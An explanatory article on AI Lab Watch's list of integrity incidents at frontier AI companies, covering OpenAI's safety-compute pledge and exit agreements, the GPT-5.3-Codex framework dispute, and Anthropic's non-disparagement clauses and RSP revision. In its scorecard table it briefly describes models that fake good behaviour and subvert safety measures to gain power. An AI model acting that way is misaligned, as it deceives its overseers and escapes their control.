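# AI Lab Watch's list of integrity incidents at frontier AI companies

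## What is the list, who made it and what does it collect?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, tracked what AI companies were doing about safety on the website AI Lab Watch from April 2024 to September 2025. Its page "AI companies' integrity incidents" collects cases from frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. An integrity incident is an occasion when critics say a company broke a promise, misled people or otherwise acted in a way that affects whether others can trust its word.

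On AI Lab Watch's homepage, Stein-Perlman says he is motivated by the worry that powerful future AIs will cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He does not explain there how companies' honesty bears on that risk, but the connection is fairly direct. In 2024 hardly any American law governed how companies tested or guarded their most capable models, so outsiders relied on what the companies promised to do and reported having done. If those statements are unreliable, so is much of the public evidence about safety.

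### History of the site

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In his launch post he called it unincorporated, unfunded and "just me", although Michael Keenan did most of the web development. The site centred on a scorecard that gave companies weighted percentage ratings for their safety practices. He had originally wanted it to attract attention. Replying to readers of the post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he wrote that he had realised some weeks earlier that it wouldn't, and that he had launched largely to get feedback. He thought a version built for publicity would need criteria less focused on existential risk, a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts to do the scoring, and he expected somebody else to build one soon. One reader later complained that the site still gave no information about its author or his credentials.

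An early commenter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, who posts as Dan H, wanted companies to gain or lose points for how they behave towards legislation. Another wanted to know whether a company had a record of making and keeping commitments of any kind. Neither idea became a category on the scorecard, but the site later added pages related to both. According to *Frontier AI Companies*, an index of posts on LessWrong, where Stein-Perlman also published, he announced a page of companies' commitments on 29 May 2024 and the integrity page on 10 July. A page on companies' policy advocacy came between them, in June.

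A commitment is a company's public statement that it will do something, made alone or in an agreement with a government. When Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch's commitments page, he argued that a company that identifies a good action should usually announce it as well as take it, because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and may lead competitors to do the same. He also wanted companies to distinguish plans from binding commitments. For measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company acting alone, he suggested a conditional promise, in which the company commits to the measure if it is assured that all its frontier rivals will adopt it too, and explains what would count as assurance. The integrity page complements the commitments page, since someone who urges companies to make more commitments has reason to track whether they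 keep them.

The site is now dormant. Stein-Perlman wrote on the homepage that he had stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. Nobody appears to have taken it over. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, still showed a September 2025 issue as the latest in mid-2026. In a forum profile from the same year, Stein-Perlman lists the site under "previously" and says he now researches donation opportunities. His more recent posts concern philanthropy, including a stint recommending grants for SFF, a fund that supports AI safety work. The list therefore records only what one person had noticed by the autumn of 2025 at the latest, so readers can't infer anything from the absence of a later event.

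### How the list differs from the scorecard

People who cite AI Lab Watch often mean its scorecard, which measures something different from the list of integrity incidents. The 2025 version had seven categories. The table shows each category's weight, what Stein-Perlman looked for, and the percentages he gave the three leading companies on AI Lab Watch in July 2025.

| Category | Weight | What he looked for | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
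|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and preparation to check how models would act when the stakes are high | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Preparation for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Published research on extreme risks, and help for outside researchers | 68% | 56% | 37% |
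| Misuse prevention | 12% | Preparation to stop customers from causing catastrophic harm with a model | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and code against the most capable attackers | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risk | 8% | Disclosure of incidents, risks and capabilities | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | Plans for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving hard | 14% | 26% | 0% |

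The overall score is the weighted average of the seven category scores. For Anthropic in July 2025, risk assessment contributed 0.27 × 44, or about 12 points, and safety research contributed 0.14 × 68, or about 9.5. The other five categories added about 6, for a total of 27%. Risk assessment and safety research also account for roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's ten-point lead over OpenAI. Giving more weight to security, where both companies scored close to zero, would shrink that lead.

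The overall scores that month were 27% for Anthropic, 21% for DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI, 5% for Meta, 3% each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1% for DeepSeek. On the same page, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and explained that the weights and many of the individual scores were largely judgment calls. In 2024, Dan H had objected under the launch post for AI Lab Watch that the first version concentrated on AI systems escaping human control while presenting itself as a tracker of extreme risks in general. He also thought its security ratings looked reversed, since large technology companies have far more experience protecting their assets than start-ups do. When a reader on the EA Forum made a similar point about Google, Stein-Perlman agreed but said he could not find objective criteria, checkable from public information, that would capture Google's advantage.

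The integrity page is in the site's Resources section, which Stein-Perlman describes as "not connected to the scorecard", so incidents do not lower a company's score. There was some overlap at first. Dan H reckoned that the first version of the scorecard gave a fifth of its internal governance points to companies that did not use non-disparagement agreements, in which departing employees promise not to criticise the company. None of the scorecard's seven categories in 2025 is for governance or honesty. Anthropic could therefore rank first on the scorecard and also, by Stein-Perlman's account, have more integrity incidents than most.

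Dan H also complained that the scorecard gave generous credit for voluntary commitments, which are easy to break. This is a fair objection to a rating system, because a company earns points as soon as it makes a promise. The integrity page covers what happens after the promise is made.

### What counts as an incident

Stein-Perlman announced the list in a post of a few lines, AI Lab Watch's *New page*, which contains no formal test for inclusion. The closest thing to one is his reply to a reader who had noticed how short the Google DeepMind section was. He gave the company modest credit because, to his knowledge, it had seldom been "caught lying or breaking promises or being shady". Lying and breaking promises are reasonably definite, but "being shady" leaves a good deal to the compiler's judgment. As "caught" implies, a list made from public information can include only what has come to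 light.

The remark covers quite different kinds of conduct, and what a case proves depends on which kind it is. The division below is useful for reading Stein-Perlman's list or any similar one, though it is not his own.

The clearest case is a broken promise. Suppose a company announces that outside experts will have four weeks to test each new model before release, then gives them four days with the next one. To prove the breach, a critic needs the text of the promise and evidence of what the company did. People often disagree about what the text commits the company to. Many of the promises at issue come from a company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best known. These documents are long, companies revise them, and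 they mix firm commitments with statements of intent. If a company wrote "we aim to" rather than "we will", falling short may be disappointing, but it doesn't break a promise.

A statement can be misleading without breaking a promise. Suppose a company publishes a system card (also called a model card), the report that accompanies a model and describes its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The card says that independent experts tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, but they tested an early version that was much less capable than the one on sale. The statement is literally true, but most readers will wrongly believe that the experts tested the version on sale. A critic has to show what an ordinary reader would understand and, to accuse the company of dishonesty, that the people who wrote the statement knew this understanding was false. The second part is usually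 hard to prove from outside, so the same episode can look like deceit to a critic and careless drafting to the company.

Companies also change their policies openly. For example, a company might promise to pause development if a model passes some danger threshold, then a year later, before any model has passed it, publish a new version without the pause and explain why. It has deceived nobody, and there are good reasons not to treat every such revision as an offence. Early safety policies contained guesses, and a company that is harshly criticised each time it corrects one will learn to write vaguer policies or leave bad ones alone. But a promise gives very little protection if its maker can withdraw it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Whether a revision is an offence depends largely on its timing, whether the original text reserved a right to amend, and whether anyone, such as an employee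 or a legislator, had relied on the promise. Following Stein-Perlman's advice about conditional commitments, a company that expects to need flexibility can write the conditions into the promise at the start to avoid later arguments about whether it kept its word.

The last kind is conduct that damages trust without breaking a promise or involving a false statement. For example, a company might cancel a researcher's access to its model a week after the researcher publishes an unflattering test of it. Even if the terms of service allow this, it gives other researchers a reason to keep quiet, which makes the public record on the company less informative. Non-disparagement agreements can have the same effect. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman listed good commitments that no company had yet made, including one never to use such agreements except to protect trade secrets and dangerous information. A company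 that used one at that time could hardly have been breaking a promise of that sort. Yet the integrity page has a section on non-disparagement at Anthropic, which suggests that he did not limit the page to broken promises.

Real cases often fit more than one of these categories. For example, a company may openly change a policy, which is legitimate, but misleadingly describe the change as a minor clarification. Whoever compiles a list has to decide whether to count that as one incident, two or none.

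### Arrangement by company, and a comparison he dropped

The page has a section for each company that Stein-Perlman had cases on, and he asked readers to send suggestions. One of the first, posted under the announcement, was to add recent information from the researcher Neel Nanda to the Anthropic section. Such additions depend on who is reading, and his readers were mostly people on forums concerned with AI risk. He acknowledged that his own circle in the San Francisco Bay Area was especially aware of events at Anthropic.

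He originally planned to include a higher-level analysis that evaluated and compared the companies. He told readers of AI Lab Watch that he gave this up because he had little confidence in his high-level judgments on the subject, and less in those he could justify to others. He also thought it impossible to summarise the page well, and warned that it is easy to read too much into the length of a section.

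Stein-Perlman declined to rank the companies on integrity, which is a bigger difference between the list and the scorecard than their subjects are. On the scorecard he was willing to put percentages on judgment calls, with a disclaimer. His caution about integrity is reasonable because incidents have no common unit. A missed deadline for publishing a report and a contract that silences former staff each take up one entry. A reader who wants to compare OpenAI with Anthropic therefore has to go through the cases and see what the company had promised in each, what it did and how it replied.

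## Did OpenAI keep its promises on safety computing and departing staff?

Stein-Perlman didn't name any OpenAI cases when he announced the list on AI Lab Watch, but in posts on LessWrong in 2024 he criticised the company over its pledge of computing power for safety research and the contracts it gave departing staff. Both disputes are partly about how OpenAI replied to its critics.

### The computing pledge

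In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI wrote in the opening paragraph of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was starting this team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute means the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Further down the page, OpenAI wrote that the 20% would go towards "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. It described the new team as its main bet in basic research, but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

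Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, May 2024).

According to these sources, the Superalignment team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Five sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had been short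 of compute from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and members of a disbanded team may well resent the company that disbanded it. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name after he resigned, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and when OpenAI answered critics later that summer, it argued about what the pledge had meant. It is fairly safe to say that the team got much less than a fifth, but harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise as a result.

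In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was actually dedicating if not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period, and was still upholding that commitment. He added that it had always covered safety work across the company, not only one team. Altman made the same point in an X post reproduced by NDTV (2024), which described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

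Stein-Perlman called this "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. He partly corrected himself after finding the fuller version of the pledge. In it, OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said many teams would work on it, so it had not strictly promised the compute to one team. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment, because it gave the Superalignment team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would arrive.

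The fuller wording supports Kwon on which team the compute was for, but much less on what work it was for. In the 2023 post, OpenAI described the team's research as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias, so the pledge covered a narrower problem than AI safety in general. If OpenAI now counts the compute it spends on stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice toward the pledge, it is including work that it originally treated as separate.

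OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount, but the senators asked about 20% of OpenAI's compute, which grows as the company does. Altman left out the words "secured to date" in his post, and NDTV reported the promise simply as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Kwon kept the fixed baseline, but only in the words "had secured", which are easy to miss. Stein-Perlman thought Kwon's sentence was close to the most misleading way of making the point.

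The amount promised depends heavily on how the pledge is read. Suppose a company promises 20% of its computing capacity over four years, starts with 100 units and doubles its capacity every year. It has 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the four years, or 1,500 unit-years in total (a unit-year is one unit running for one year). The table gives three ways to read the promise.

| Reading of the promise | Unit-years for safety | Share of four-year total |
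|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all capacity, as it grows | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original capacity (20 units), held for all four years | 80 | About 5% |
| A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over four years (5 units a year) | 20 | About 1% |

Safety research gets fifteen times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Faster growth would widen the gap. The bottom row corresponds to a possibility raised by one of Kahn's sources, who said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or some variable amount.

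The same source suggested that a variable schedule might provide 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under such a schedule, OpenAI could give the team very little compute for ten months without technically breaking its pledge. The four years don't end until July 2027, so critics can't yet show from the timetable alone that the company has broken it. But OpenAI's stated goal was to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within those four years, and holding back most of the compute until the last year would be an odd way to pursue that goal.

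The evidence comes close to proving that OpenAI literally broke its promise. The charge that OpenAI misled people is stronger. The company announced the team and the 20% in a single sentence and turned down the team's requests for compute. It then told senators that the pledge had always covered something broader. Most of the evidence for this charge is OpenAI's own published wording, from which we can't tell whether anyone meant to mislead in 2023 or the announcement was just loosely drafted.

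### The exit agreements

Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Their fear came from OpenAI's exit agreements, which Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed on 17 May 2024. In a passage that Willison quotes, Piper described a contract that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the restriction existed. Anyone who declined to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

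Companies sometimes pay departing employees for their silence, for example with severance pay or unvested shares, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. A LessWrong commenter at first assumed that this was standard practice at a fast-growing technology company and that vested shares were safe, then withdrew the point after seeing the documents. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

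Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, wrote in a post that he had signed the agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, said he had given up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him.

Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any of its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later, Vox published a set of internal papers, including a document dated 10 April 2023 with Altman's signature. Stein-Perlman noted that the papers Altman had signed gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman had known. Stein-Perlman allowed that Altman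 might not read every document he signs, but thought that this one seemed quite important.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the company's power over equity, but not that he knew how managers were using it when people left. His statement that OpenAI had never clawed anything back may also be true, since the company would have had no need to if nearly everyone signed. But Stein-Perlman considered the statement misleading because OpenAI had apparently made the threat regularly.

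OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees in a message reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024) that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also told CNBC, as Quartz reported, that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Kwon repeated this exception to the senators in July. The exception is reasonable where both sides gave something up, though outsiders can't tell how many people these agreements still bind. Stein-Perlman called the release great news, but he noted that OpenAI had spoken of people who signed a "standard exit agreement" and wondered whether a substantial number had signed something else.

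OpenAI had not previously promised to avoid such contracts, so the agreements are best classed as conduct that damages trust without breaking a promise. The evidence for them is very strong and includes the documents, accounts from people who faced the choice, and an apology from the chief executive. Altman's claim of ignorance would count as a misleading statement if it were false, but the evidence that it was false is only suggestive. The agreements also weaken the evidence on everything else OpenAI did in those years, because the people best placed to describe it stood to lose a great deal of money by speaking.

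### Access to share sales

OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff relied on tender offers, in which investors buy shares at a set price, to sell theirs. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could exclude anyone who refused to sign from all future tender offers and still truthfully say it had cancelled nobody's equity.

Former staff already had worse access than current staff. OpenAI had held three rounds of sales by June 2024, and former employees typically had to wait months longer to take part, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2024) reposted. OpenAI also excluded former employees who had joined competitors. This was a serious restriction for safety researchers, because the other employers who need their skills are often competitors. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within two weeks of announcing his resignation.

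OpenAI changed these rules later that month. Another CNBC report, also reposted by Newsio (2024), describes an internal document that put former employees at competitors in the same category as other former staff. If people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would still put current staff first and could cut back how much former staff sold.

The senators gave OpenAI an opportunity to confirm the change publicly by asking whether it would remove any other provisions it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns, for example by excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not answer the question. Stein-Perlman found the reply confusing. He thought even a totally ruthless company would have no incentive to exclude former staff at that point, because it would look so bad, and would have good reason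 to say that it wouldn't. The vague answer left former employees slightly more afraid than they needed to be. In May, a LessWrong commenter had pointed out that OpenAI's statement also did not mention a clause that let the company buy back units at any time at "fair market value".

When SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, offered to buy employees' shares at $210 each in December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the rules that had made it harder for former employees to sell. This is good evidence that the June policy was real. But the policy is weaker protection than a public commitment never to use share sales against critics, since a company can revise an internal policy without telling anyone outside.

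### Helen Toner's claims about Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and one of the four directors who made the decision, gave examples on a podcast the following May. *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the main ones. Toner said the board had no warning of ChatGPT's release in 2022. She also said Altman did not tell directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. She said he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked. Hetzner reported that she also said on the podcast that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote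 a paper that favoured Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's.

OpenAI said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and cited an independent review of Altman's firing. The reviewers concluded that the board did not fire him over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. Toner's complaint was about statements to the board, which are not on that list, so the review's conclusion and her account can both be true.

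If Toner is right, Altman made misleading statements to the people responsible for supervising him. The public evidence for her account is moderate. She was there, but she also lost her board seat in a fight with Altman. Her account matches the board's explanation at the time of the firing, and Murati has since described a comparable episode under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Murati now runs another AI company, and her testimony concerns what Altman told an executive rather than the board, so it supports Toner's general picture without confirming Toner's particular claims.

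The testimony came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, over the company's move away from its non-profit origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Since the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was honest with Murati or the board.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

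A more recent dispute, over OpenAI's safety framework, began in February 2026. It resembles the incidents on Stein-Perlman's list but isn't on it, because he had already stopped maintaining his site. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, made the accusation, which Gallagher summarises in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that under the Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model acting against its developers' intentions rather than against people misusing it. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the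 measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

According to Gallagher, OpenAI argues that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company says it meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model also demonstrates long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. The parties therefore disagree about whether a High rating in cybersecurity is enough by itself to require the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

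OpenAI's version of the rule makes some sense, because a model that is good at breaking into computers but soon loses track of what it is doing is less able to cause harm on its own initiative. But OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Under its reading, it could release a model capable of long-range autonomy without the safeguards because no test had detected that ability. A more cautious company would assume that the model has the ability until it could show otherwise.

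If the critics have read the framework correctly, OpenAI broke a promise. That promise may also have been legally binding, because California's SB 53 requires frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The evidence about what OpenAI did is strong, since the rating and the admission are in its own safety report. It is less clear what the framework required, and Gallagher's account comes from the organisation that made the accusation. OpenAI deserves some credit for including the admission, although anyone who read only the introduction would have thought that the required safeguards were in place. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model's release, so OpenAI could release the model based on its own interpretation.

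## What are the cases against Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Stein-Perlman's list covered Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements from the start and had a short section on Google DeepMind. In July 2024 he told a reader of AI Lab Watch that he knew of no integrity incidents at xAI, apart from its owner Elon Musk's personal affairs. The main disputes over Google, Meta and xAI arose in 2025, while he was still maintaining the site, but the 2024 announcement can't show whether he added them to the list. Anthropic's largest policy change came in February 2026, after he had stopped maintaining the site.

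### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

About six weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar contracts. Citing private information, he said the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise.

Nanda then confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there. He also published the wording. He and Anthropic each agreed not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential. Under the non-disparagement clause, he could still report crimes and regulatory breaches and make disclosures that British employment law protects. The clause had no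 general exception for publicly criticising the company's safety practices.

In return, Nanda received a cash payment. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes for him. Nanda had no equity to lose, and refusing Anthropic's offer would only have meant going without new money. Under the OpenAI terms that Willison quoted, people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Nanda still thought in hindsight that he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and said he hadn't seriously considered refusing to sign.

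The secrecy was similar at both companies, and it does harm of its own. If ten people leave a company and none criticises it, an outsider will probably take their silence as a mildly good sign. The outsider would think differently if they knew that several had accepted money to stay silent, but a confidential agreement prevents those people from saying so.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied to Habryka in July that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. Anyone who had signed could now disclose that they had, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. Jack Clark,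 another cofounder, confirmed this as the company's official position, according to a note in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*.

McCandlish also regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" on whether people could disclose them. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade disclosure. Nanda said his own agreement had been very explicit, but that McCandlish might not have known about it. Anthropic then explained that it was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements.

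A clause that covers an agreement's "existence" is clear. McCandlish's sentence could still be literally true, since other contracts may have been unclear, but it was misleading because most readers would have concluded from it that nobody had signed an explicit ban on disclosure. There is little evidence that he meant to mislead them.

Anthropic's best defence is that such clauses are ordinary. A start-up founder in the discussion had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both included non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Copying a standard template is a much smaller fault than setting out to threaten former employees. One employee who left Anthropic in June 2023 also said the company had never offered them such an agreement. But by McCandlish's account, Anthropic started removing the terms two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, and it told the public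 only after Habryka had raised the matter.

Anthropic released Nanda from both clauses when he asked. It also promises in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. This fixes the worst feature of the old agreements, although Anthropic can still use such clauses to restrict criticism on other subjects.

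### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Once he was free to criticize Anthropic, Nanda mainly objected to its willingness to push the frontier of AI capabilities and so intensify competition between companies. He thought the company should at least explain its position publicly, and saw a clear shift in its policies since its first Claude model.

Several people believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and early investor in Anthropic, came to believe this was company policy after talking to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The writer Gwern Branwen said a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 left him with the same impression. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but give the public access only to second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor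 to move first. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested early in Anthropic, had understood the same.

The written evidence is weaker. In a 2023 essay on its views about AI safety, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for research before offering it to the public. It began releasing the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This fits what the investors said they had heard, but the essay describes one past decision and contains no promise about later models.

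In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. Some employees later told a critic at a social event that holding back from the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company had generally been trying to do a couple of years earlier. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in March 2024 that the strategy was now to "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP" (the Responsible Scaling Policy). When McCandlish appeared on LessWrong, Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to confirm publicly that the RSP had replaced the old policy, if it had.

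The evidence that Amodei left people with this impression is fairly good, since they described it separately and in similar terms. It is much harder to establish whether he made a commitment. He may have described a current plan that his listeners took for a permanent rule, changed his mind, or chosen words that would reassure investors without binding him. Even the first explanation is somewhat damaging, because a chief executive raising large sums of money has a duty to notice what investors think he has promised. If the RSP did replace the earlier restraint, more depended on it than before.

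### The 2026 change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic built the original RSP, published in September 2023, around conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company had to have matching safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL, before it went further. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally". It suggested that the most notable part was its commitment to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

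In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also sets safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

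Anthropic still promises to delay, but only under certain conditions, which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first three rows below summarise Anthropic's commitments, and the fourth is a case they don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
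| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

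The last situation matters most because several companies are close together at the frontier, and one careless competitor is enough to cause it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop in that situation if its own safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

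In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic said governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

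Critics say Anthropic abandoned its main safety promise under competitive pressure, the situation in which the promise was supposed to matter. One critic had argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was already quietly weakening the policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. According to the critic, Anthropic removed this promise from later versions without announcing the change or listing it in the change log, and treated the policy more as a way to communicate than as a commitment to keep when it was inconvenient. A commenter on LessWrong objected that company leaders sometimes need to change their minds, and that a fair critic would ask how much of the gap between their words and actions comes from deceit and how much from a change of mind. Anthropic's published reasons for version 3.0 fit a change of mind,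 but they also support the critic's doubt that the company would keep its commitments once they became inconvenient.

The best argument that Anthropic broke no promise is that the policy always allowed for this change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the RSP, and that it had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Anthropic also announced the change, gave its reasons, and said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued, had not yet arisen.

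The best opposing argument is that the promise had value only because it was unilateral. Suppose a factory owner promises to filter the factory's smoke whatever other factories do, then withdraws the promise because the others haven't installed filters. The owner may have reserved the right to change the policy, but the neighbours were counting on the part the owner removed. Anthropic had advertised its commitment to pause in much the same way. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the first version as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Even *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

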